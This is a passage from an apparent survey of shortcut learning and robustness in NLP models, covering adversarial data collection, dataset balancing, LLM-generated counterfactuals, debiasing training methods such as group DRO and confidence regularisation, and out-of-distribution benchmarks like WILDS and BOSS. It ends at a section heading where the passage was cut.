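In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that a model gets wrong, while the model answers them live. Adversarial NLI is a set of inference pairs that workers wrote this way in three rounds, against BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. After each round, the developers added the new pairs to the training data for the next model. Dynabench is a website that lets researchers collect such data continuously.

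When used as tests, these examples have some of the same bias as filtered data. Phang and colleagues trained their models on ordinary inference data and tested them on Adversarial NLI. On the second and third rounds, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether such examples make good training data. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either normally or to fool a model, with a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled it. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of each kind of question, drawn from the same passages. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on 11,330 questions of either kind.

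| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on normal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 42.9% | 74.4% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful only | 49.2% | 67.9% |

Keeping the failed attempts preserved most of the gain on hard questions and avoided most of the loss on normal ones. This suggests that much of the loss comes from discarding examples the model already gets right, which filtering also does.

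Training on the adversarial questions also improved scores on similar questions that another team had collected, by 6 to 9 points for RoBERTa. But on 12 outside datasets, including trivia, biomedical questions and school exams, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than models trained on normal ones. The adversarial questions more often involved numbers, so the workers may have found one weakness and kept returning to it. Collecting questions over a longer period may work better. Phang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models trained on data from many successive rounds performed better.

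### Can data be too balanced?

New models kept solving the filtered datasets. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best scores rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG and from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag within a year or two. The paper calls this an arms race and argues that nobody can win it by balancing, which means adding or deleting examples until a feature is equally common with every label.

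Their argument starts with four reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data pass the single-word test from the previous section. A model can still memorise the pairs of words, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good". To prevent this, developers would have to balance the pairs too, for example by adding a "very good" with a negative label. But the pairs are the only evidence of the label in these reviews, so balancing them would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information about the label.

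Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that perfect balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift. A model trained on a dataset with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would not learn this, so it would have no basis for inferring the recipient's mood when the text does not mention it.

The mathematical point is correct, but it applies only to a degree of balance that no real filter reaches. Models could still learn plenty from the data AFLite kept, and Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that partial balancing can help. The evidence on whether filtering makes models lose useful knowledge is mixed. Le Bras and colleagues tested their models on inferences that need common sense or facts about the world. The model trained on filtered data scored 53.9%, compared with 51.8% for the model trained on all the data and 56.4% for one trained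 on a random sample of the same size as the filtered set. Filtering may have removed some useful examples, but the differences are small. Fine-tuning on balanced data also need not erase what a model learned in pretraining.

He's distinction between irrelevant and necessary features, described in the first section, answers part of the argument. Balancing the data for an irrelevant feature, such as a film's title, removes the misleading link without removing anything the model needs. Necessary features are harder to handle. In one experiment, RoBERTa learned from MNLI pairs chosen so that high word overlap did not predict the label, but its accuracy still changed when the overlap was low. He explains that pairs with little overlap require other knowledge, such as which different words mean the same thing, and the training pairs gave the model too little practice with it for balancing alone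 to solve the problem.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have models abstain or ask the user when context is missing, and they would replace large-scale fine-tuning with a few examples or none.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models can edit text far more cheaply than crowd workers, and perhaps with more variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model rewrite film reviews more freely than minimal edits allowed. In some settings, the rewritten reviews were better training data than the human edits.

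Román Jaimes applied the idea to SNLI in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (December 2025). The work started with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model that scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. The repair had three stages.

The first was to find two-word phrases that give away the label. Each phrase w and label l got the score

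log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The first factor favours common phrases, but only mildly because it uses a logarithm. The second measures how strongly the phrase is associated with the label. "Nobody is" appears only in contradictions and scores about 8.3. "In the" is far more common, but only 42% of its uses are in contradictions, and it scores a little over 2. An older formula that used the plain count ranked "in the" first.

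Next, GPT-5 mini rewrote the premises of pairs containing such phrases and left the hypotheses unchanged. In one pair, it moved two boys on a trampoline "inside", which changed "The boys are outside" from entailed to contradicted. Each hypothesis now occurs with two labels, so a model cannot determine the right one from the hypothesis alone. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each rewrite, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both approved.

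In the last stage, the model was trained further on 14,631 original pairs and their 14,631 rewritten versions. One copy of the model was trained on these alone, and another was also trained on an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, with a new sample drawn for each of three passes through the data. As with contrast sets, consistency in the table is the share of the 468 test pairs for which the model labeled both versions correctly.

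| ELECTRA-Small | Ordinary SNLI | Original and rewritten pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Trained further on original and rewritten pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| With fresh ordinary pairs added | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Without the ordinary pairs, the model lost 5.3 points on SNLI. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. Including those pairs reduced the loss to one point, or about 100 more errors on the 10,000 validation pairs, and kept the whole gain in consistency.

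The test pairs came from the same phrase list, rewriting model and judges as the training pairs. Román Jaimes did not test the model on MNLI, HANS or any other outside data, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to other text. The fix targets clues in the hypothesis, so there is no particular reason to expect it to remove the word-overlap shortcut.

The rewrites also introduced an imbalance, because they turn neutral pairs into entailments or contradictions but never produce a neutral pair. A model that learned to recognise the rewriting model's style could rule out "neutral" whenever it saw a rewritten premise, which would raise its score on the test. Nobody has checked whether ELECTRA does this, but the 2024 study of machine-written hypotheses described in the previous section found that language models leave similar clues.

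Automatic checking may let some wrong labels through as well, as it did with UNMASK's rewrites.

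## From 2019: removing shortcuts by changing the training method

Deleting or rewriting training examples can remove useful evidence along with a shortcut. From 2019, researchers tried leaving the data unchanged and adjusting how much a model learns from each example. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss, so it does not steer a model away from a shortcut that works on most examples.

### Training alongside a weak model

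Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used two models. They first trained a weak model that had access only to the shortcut. For word overlap in MNLI, its inputs were features such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They then froze the weak model and trained the main model in combination with it:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

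Here p and b are the probabilities that the main model and the weak model assign to the labels. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the products to sum to 1. The loss depends on the combined probabilities p̂, but training changes only the main model. After training, developers use the main model alone.

Suppose a pair has high word overlap, and the weak model gives entailment 90%, neutral 5% and contradiction 5%. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label a probability of one third, so the combined probabilities are also 90%, 5% and 5%.

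- If the right answer is entailment, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The main model alone would have a loss of −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10. Little is left to learn from this pair.
- If the right answer is neutral, the loss is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00. To raise the combined probability of "neutral" to 50%, the main model has to give it about 90% on its own.

The exceptions to the shortcut therefore have the most influence on training. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) developed the same method at about the same time and worked out how much each example changes the main model. An example has no effect if the weak model is completely certain of the correct label, and the same effect as in ordinary training if the weak model gives every label the same probability.

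He and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a weak model based on word overlap, negation and length. On the HANS challenge set, the F1 score for non-entailed pairs rose from 8 to 71 for the first overlap rule, from 0 to 41 for the second and from 12 to 61 for the third. Scores for entailed pairs rose too. On ordinary MNLI pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. The accuracy of a much simpler main model that ignores word order fell further, from 72.2% to 58.8%. Deleting every training pair that the weak model got right lowered BERT's accuracy to 51.7%.

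The weak model should capture the shortcut and little else. One of He and colleagues' weak models used all the words in both sentences but not their order, and it scored 81.2% on SNLI. Much of that accuracy presumably came from real evidence about meaning, so training then did little to teach the main model to use that evidence. The simple main model's accuracy on SNLI dropped from 85.3% to 62.6%.

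Clark and colleagues got less impressive results. Their two-model method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% but lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which weights each example by one minus the weak model's probability for the right answer, did better on both, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. But it did not help on Jia and Liang's test, which adds a distracting sentence to each paragraph. The two-model method raised F1 on that test from 42.5 to 47.2 but lowered it on ordinary paragraphs from 80.6 to 78.6.

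Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. To test what happens when they aren't, Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of each hypothesis that usually gave away the label, and another at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model learned to treat it as evidence against the label it indicated, to cancel out the weak model's mistakes. On test pairs where the first token was random, the main model gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for a model that ignored the token.

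Their solution was to let the main model decide how far to trust the weak one on each example x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b)

This worked on the artificial tokens, but on other tasks g(x) often fell close to zero. The main model then trained almost as if the weak model were absent, and could learn the shortcut as usual. A penalty that discouraged this raised F1 on the distracting sentences to 51.8 but lowered it to 75.9 on ordinary paragraphs. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test set, so the gain is probably overstated.

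### Lowering the model's confidence

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that the accuracy lost on MNLI was largely on pairs that the weak model could solve, because the main model had hardly trained on them. Putting the weak model back after training restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the failures on HANS.

Their alternative, confidence regularisation, uses all the examples but teaches the model to be less sure of those that the shortcut solves:

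1. Fine-tune a "teacher" model in the ordinary way and record its probabilities p₁, p₂, … for the labels of each training example.
2. Train a weak model on the shortcut. Let β be the probability it gives to the right label.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities: target for label j = pⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−β)
4. Train a new copy of the model to reproduce these targets.

Suppose the teacher gives entailment 90% and the other two labels 5% each. If the shortcut predicts the right answer well (β = 0.9), the targets become about 40%, 30% and 30%. If it predicts the answer badly (β = 0.1), they stay close to the originals, at about 87%, 6.5% and 6.5%. Entailment remains the most likely label in both cases, so the model can still learn the answer.

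BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, about the same as with the two-model method (69.2%). Accuracy on the MNLI test set rose by 0.1 points, whereas the two-model method lowered it by 1.6. The expected calibration error on MNLI also fell, from 9.0 to 5.4 points. Only part of the gain on HANS came from the weak model, since training a copy on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities already gave 64.4%.

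Confidence regularisation helped less when the task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. A model can classify almost 80% of the training pairs correctly from word overlap alone, so most of the softened targets were close to uniform and the model learned little from them. The table shows accuracy on ordinary duplicates and on PAWS, the challenge set of question pairs with nearly the same words.

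| BERT trained on Quora pairs | Ordinary duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Two-model method | 80.8% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Both methods made the model label fewer pairs as duplicates, which corrected some errors and caused others. Adding more exceptions to the training data helped. With 2,500 PAWS pairs added, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same data.

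### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training does not need a weak model, but someone has to sort the training examples into groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the parameters θ that give

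min over θ of [max over groups g of E_g(θ)]

where E_g is the average loss in group g. In other words, it makes the highest group loss as low as possible.

Suppose one group has 95% of the examples and the other 5%, and training could produce either of two models:

| | Error in the 95% group | Error in the 5% group | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 60% | 4.9% | 60% |
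| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

Ordinary training favors A because its average error is lower. Group DRO favors B because its worst-group error is 50 points lower, even though its average error is 1.3 points higher.

The algorithm can't try every possible model, so it gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights during training. It repeatedly multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With η = 1, equal starting weights and A's error rates as the losses, updating both groups once raises the small group's weight from 50% to 64%. The small group's examples then change the model more. If the small group's loss falls below the large group's, its weight starts to fall.

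Fixed weights may not achieve the same result as group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled all six MNLI groups equally often, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% from ordinary training and 77.7% from group DRO. Equal sampling seemed to overemphasise the rarest group at the expense of the others. The researchers also constructed an example in which no fixed weights lead to the model with the lowest worst-group loss. This can happen with neural networks because their loss is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters.

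Group DRO also fails if training goes on too long. BERT can fit nearly every training example, and after enough training its accuracy on the training data was at least 99% in every group, with or without group DRO. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. Worst-group accuracy on the test data was only 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% without. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) suggests a likely reason: very large models may memorise the exceptions to a shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. Stopping early prevented this and produced the 77.7% worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy with early stopping was 81.4%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training.

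### Using fewer group labels

Group labels can be expensive. To group online comments by the identities they mention, for example, people would have to check every comment for every identity. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided this for the training data. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a model briefly in the ordinary way.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
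3. Train a new model on all the data, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times.

The method assumes that a briefly trained model has learned the shortcut but not the exceptions, so many of its errors should be exceptions. On MNLI this was only partly true. The collected errors included 67.1% of the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation), but those pairs made up only 2.2% of the errors, compared with 1.0% of the training data. Some of the other repeated examples may have been ambiguous or mislabelled.

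Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that retraining only a classifier's last layer can reduce its reliance on shortcuts. That layer computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract. If those features include both the shortcut and the real evidence, changing the weights may be enough.

Their clearest evidence comes from images. A network learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, because it often relied on the background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It had learned what the birds looked like but gave the background too much weight.

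The fix keeps the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can take minutes on a single graphics processor. Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with the other methods on MNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Each CivilComments group combines a toxicity label with one of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim. All the text models were versions of BERT.

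| Method | Group labels needed | MNLI average | MNLI worst group | CivilComments average | CivilComments worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 82.8% | 65.9% | 92.1% | 55.6% |
| JTT | Held-out data, for tuning | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out data, for tuning and training | 82.1% | 74.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and held-out data | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

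Every method raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy. On MNLI, last-layer retraining gained 8.8 points for the worst group and lost 0.7 on average, while JTT gained less and lost more. On CivilComments, the three methods were within a point of each other for the worst group. Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO on this dataset, so much of the gain may be largely unrelated to identities.

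Developers still need group labels to choose JTT's settings, such as how long to train the first model. Liu and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the worst group was blond men. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, but 40.6% when they chose them by average accuracy. Ordinary training had reached 47.2%, so a developer without group labels could have made accuracy on blond men worse by using JTT. The labelled set can be small, though. On the bird photographs, 119 labelled examples were enough to match the result with the full held-out set. The harder requirement may be that someone must already know the shortcut to define the groups.

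### When another shortcut remains

A model that stops using one shortcut may use another, or keep the old one in a slightly different form. The BERT model that He and colleagues trained not to rely on word overlap did much better on HANS, but not on a test that reduces the overlap by adding an irrelevant phrase to the hypothesis. Its F1 on entailed pairs in that test was 15.0, compared with 19.2 after ordinary training.

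Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, studied several shortcuts at once by training image classifiers on photographs in which the background, an added watermark or both could reveal the correct label. The models relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. The researchers infer that removing a weak shortcut could make a model depend more on a strong one. The experiment did not test this directly, but they cite an earlier image study in which reducing one shortcut amplified others.

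Zhao and colleagues' method works without a list of shortcuts. It trains one model with a penalty for confident mistakes, then trains a second model to imitate the first. During the second model's training, it randomly hides some of the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word or image patch counts. This makes it harder for the model to rely on the same few words every time. They report better results on challenge sets for both text and images, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

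Another general approach, weight regularisation, penalises large weights in the hope that the model will drop features it does not need. (Confidence regularisation is a different technique.) An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analysed such penalties in linear models in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*.

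Suppose the right answer is y = 2u, where u is a real feature, and a shortcut s always equals u in the training data. Any weights on u and s that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. The L1 penalty is the same whether the model puts all the weight on u or on s, so the model may keep s and drop u. The L2 penalty is lowest when the two weights are equal, so the model relies on both. Hong and colleagues conclude that L1 can strengthen a shortcut and that L2 can weaken real features along with shortcuts.

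They also state that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut, but it can. If u and s each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, ordinary training on enough data gives the shortcut s a weight of zero. Adding an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 to the mean squared error changes the weights to about 1.45 for u and 0.45 for s.

Last-layer retraining also uses an L1 penalty, but on data balanced so that the known shortcut no longer predicts the label. The problem could still arise with any shortcut for which the developers had not balanced the data.

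### Shortcut information inside the model

A model can stop acting on a shortcut and still contain information about it, much as Gonen and Goldberg found with gender in debiased word vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested for this with probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property of the text, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation, from the model's internal activations. The more easily a probe can predict the property, the more accessible the information is. They found that the harder a method pushed a model away from a shortcut, the more information about the shortcut its activations contained.

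*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the test on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER, a collection of claims to check against evidence. Every method it tested, except the new one it proposed, left the shortcuts easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

This is not necessarily a contradiction, because a model may have to detect word overlap in order to discount it, as in the experiment by Clark and colleagues where the main model learned to predict against a token. The bird classifier also shows that a network can represent a feature without giving it much weight. If someone later fine-tunes the model on data with the same spurious correlation, the remaining information might make the shortcut easy to relearn, but the probes do not show whether this happens.

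### Newer comparisons and larger models

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) ran all five methods on the same version of BERT. The table averages the results for MNLI, FEVER and the Quora pairs. The stress tests make changes such as adding irrelevant phrases.

| Method | Ordinary test data | Challenge sets | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
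| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| Two-model method | 86.5% | 61.0% | 63.1% |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| JTT | 86.8% | 62.2% | 64.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 87.0% | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| InterpoLL | 87.4% | 67.1% | 68.9% |

The five older methods gained 10 to 13 points over ordinary training on the challenge sets, which target known shortcuts, but less than two on the stress tests. On the challenge sets, the methods differed from each other by at most 2.2 points on average, so the choice of method seems to matter less than using one at all.

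The drop in average accuracy can be larger on other data. On a collection of tweets labelled for abuse, the two-model method raised accuracy on the minority examples from 35.6% to 53.1% but lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 69.5%. Group DRO did better on both, with 57.3% on the minority examples and 76.2% on average.

InterpoLL is the new method that Korakakis and colleagues propose. A small model first sorts the training examples into those it gets right (the majority) and those it gets wrong (the minority). While the main model trains, InterpoLL mixes the internal representation of each majority example with that of a random minority example with the same label:

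z = (1 − λ) × z_majority + λ × z_minority

The minority example's share, λ, is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always counts for at least half. Mixing the two makes the shortcut a less reliable guide to the label but keeps the features they have in common. On the tweets, InterpoLL reached 61.2% on the minority examples and 78.8% on average.

The researchers also tried InterpoLL on larger models, up to a version of Google's T5 with three billion parameters. It raised that model's accuracy on HANS from 78.9% to 84.5%. Even without InterpoLL, T5 did better than BERT's best result with any of the methods, which was 75.6%. This suggests that a stronger pretrained model can help more than a special training method.

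These results do not show whether the methods work on the large models of 2026. T5 is far smaller than those models, and the experiments on larger models compared InterpoLL only with ordinary training, so the evidence for the five older methods comes mainly from BERT. The methods would also need some adaptation, because they were designed for a classifier whose final layer chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. A chatbot's developers also may not know which groups of examples to balance.

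## From 2019: pretrained models on new domains and later dates

Better pretraining helped with distribution shift as well as with shortcuts, although pretrained models still lose accuracy on new kinds of text.

### How much pretraining helped

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, used seven datasets to train 13 models on one kind of text and test them on another. The older models included LSTMs, neural networks that read a text word by word and that here started from ready-made word vectors. The newer ones were BERT and its relatives. Each cell in the table gives a model's score on the familiar kind of text, then on the new kind. The first two rows give scores for judging how similar two sentences are in meaning (correlation with the right answers, times 100), and the last two give scores for sentiment (accuracy in percent).

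| Training text → new text | LSTM | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Long amateur film reviews → short expert ones | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Short expert film reviews → long amateur ones | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |

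The score of −1.9 means the LSTM's predictions had almost no relation to the right answers. With a different set of word vectors it scored 25.4, still far below BERT. Other shifts had little effect. BERT trained on telephone conversations from MNLI scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters, and even the LSTMs usually lost only a few points when tested on reviews of a different kind of restaurant from the one they were trained on.

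Pretraining probably helps in a similar way to structural correspondence learning. A set of labelled film reviews may never contain the word "sturdy", but if the pretraining text used it in the same contexts as "reliable", the model can already represent it as praise. The variety of the pretraining text seems to matter. RoBERTa, whose pretraining text was more varied than BERT Large's, lost less in all four rows. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, though, because one set of word vectors was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller drops than the base version, and a compressed version had larger drops on some tests.

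BERT still did badly after an extreme change of domain, such as from reviews of baby clothes to reviews of music. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) also found in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* that pretrained models were less robust than older ones when part of the data was noisy.

A model can abstain on unfamiliar text if its confidence falls there. Hendrycks and colleagues gave film-review classifiers text from other sources and set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of it. At that threshold, the LSTMs wrongly flagged between 85% and 92% of ordinary film reviews, BERT Base flagged 33%, and RoBERTa flagged 43%. RoBERTa was worse than BERT Base at detecting new text, even though it classified that text more accurately. All the error rates were too high for most practical uses.

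### New questions for an old test

A model may score lower on new text only because the new questions are harder. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by testing people on the same questions as the models. They followed the original procedure for SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, to write new questions about Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, then tested more than 100 existing SQuAD models on them.

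On the new Wikipedia questions, the models' scores differed from their original ones by 1.5 F1 points on average, so years of competition on a single test had not produced models that were good only at that test. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times questions, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively. Difficulty therefore explains only a small part of the models' losses on Reddit and Amazon. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required also explain little.

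### Telling robustness from general improvement

When Miller and colleagues plotted each model's Amazon score against its SQuAD score, the points lay near a straight line with a slope of 1.36. Fitting the rest of the line roughly to the scores they list gives

Amazon score ≈ 1.36 × SQuAD score − 48

A model that improves on SQuAD will therefore usually improve on Amazon reviews too, even if it has no special ability to handle new text. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to remove this effect. It is a model's score on the new data minus the score the line predicts from its score on the original data.

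| | SQuAD | Amazon | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (an older model) | 77.2 | 56.2 | 57.0 | −0.8 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 78.1 | +2.7 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 81.3 | +0.4 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 81.3 | +10.8 |

BERT-Large scored 24.6 points higher than BiDAF on Amazon, but its better SQuAD score accounts for 21.1 of those points. XLNet matched people on SQuAD but was more than 10 points behind them on Amazon. A straight line fits these scores only approximately, so a difference of two or three points from the line means little.

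Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a fix lowers a model's SQuAD score from 90 to 80 and leaves its Amazon score at 74.4. The line now predicts an Amazon score of 60.8 instead of 74.4, so effective robustness rises from 0 to 13.6. The 2020 image study therefore added relative robustness, the change in the score on the new data, which is 0 here. A useful fix should improve both measures.

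In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) plotted over 350 models in this way, using SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Fine-tuned models of different designs followed the same trend, as did models trained with two methods intended to improve robustness. Models that were only prompted, with a few examples or none, were well above the trend. But the best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model prompted with examples, and about the same on the other datasets. Much like the fix in the example, prompting had a smaller drop because the SQuAD score was lower to begin with.

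The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data has exceptions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found it in many image tasks, where it often explained over 98% of the variation between models. But on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on new data. For text, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested whether models that need fewer training examples cope better with shift, and found that the answer varied with the task, the dataset and how the researchers had improved the model.

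### WILDS: new users and new code

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use. Three involve text or code:

- Amazon reviews, where the model predicts star ratings for reviewers who are absent from the training data. The score is the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile, meaning that the model does better for about 90% of users. It was 53.8%, compared with an average accuracy of 71.9%.
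- CivilComments, the toxicity data from the previous section, where accuracy on the worst group was again far below the average.
- Python code, where the model predicts the next method or class name. Accuracy was 75.4% on familiar code repositories and 67.9% on new ones.

The Amazon gap overstates the unfairness to some users. If the model were equally accurate for everyone and each user had 50 reviews, chance alone would put accuracy at the 10th percentile of users at about 64%.

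Koh and colleagues tried training with CORAL, IRM and group DRO. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the averages and covariances of the model's features, and IRM penalises features for which different domains need different classifiers. All three methods scored slightly below ordinary training, with 52.4% to 53.3% on the Amazon reviews and 64.3% to 65.9% on the code. They helped only on CivilComments, where the group DRO results matched those in the previous section. The groups in CivilComments were already in the training data, so the methods could give the rare ones more weight, but they could not do this for unseen users or repositories.

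They also explained how to separate the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the new data, by testing two models on that data, one trained on the old kind of text and one whose training included the new kind. For example, in Hendrycks and colleagues' results for news questions, BERT Base trained on CNN articles scored 53.2% on CNN and 46.7% on the Daily Mail, a drop of 6.5 points. But BERT trained on the Daily Mail scored 48.2% on the Daily Mail, so the shift accounts for 1.5 points of the drop and the rest comes from harder questions.

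WILDS does not show how common large drops in performance are, because the researchers picked datasets that had them. For example, they left out shifts between product categories and over time in Amazon reviews because accuracy hardly fell.

### BOSS: were the earlier tests too easy?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that many researchers had tested models on text too similar to the training data. Researchers often trained on one collection of film reviews and tested on another, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done. Yuan and colleagues trained a large T5 model on Amazon reviews, where it scored 90.9%. It scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, which suggests no problem, but 75.2% on short reviews of films, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences people wrote to fool a model.

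BOSS is a benchmark built from such harder cases. It covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition, and question answering, with one training dataset and three dissimilar test datasets for each task. Five well-known methods for improving robustness did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller models fine-tuned on plenty of data did best on the familiar datasets, while large language models given examples in the prompt did better on the unfamiliar ones.

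The accuracy line did not always hold on BOSS. As models improved on MNLI, their accuracy on Adversarial NLI first fell and then rose. This may be because people wrote the adversarial pairs to exploit the errors of models like these, so learning the usual shortcuts makes a model worse on them until it learns something better. BOSS mixes natural shift with examples written to fool models, so its scores probably exaggerate the losses that an ordinary change of source would cause.

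Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested over 20 models and agreed that some out-of-domain tests reveal little. Contrast sets and CheckList exposed larger problems in the models, and they concluded that making models bigger was not enough to solve them. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), large language models resist mild shifts but can fail abruptly on severe ones, such as a different language or highly specialised jargon.

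### Text from after the training data

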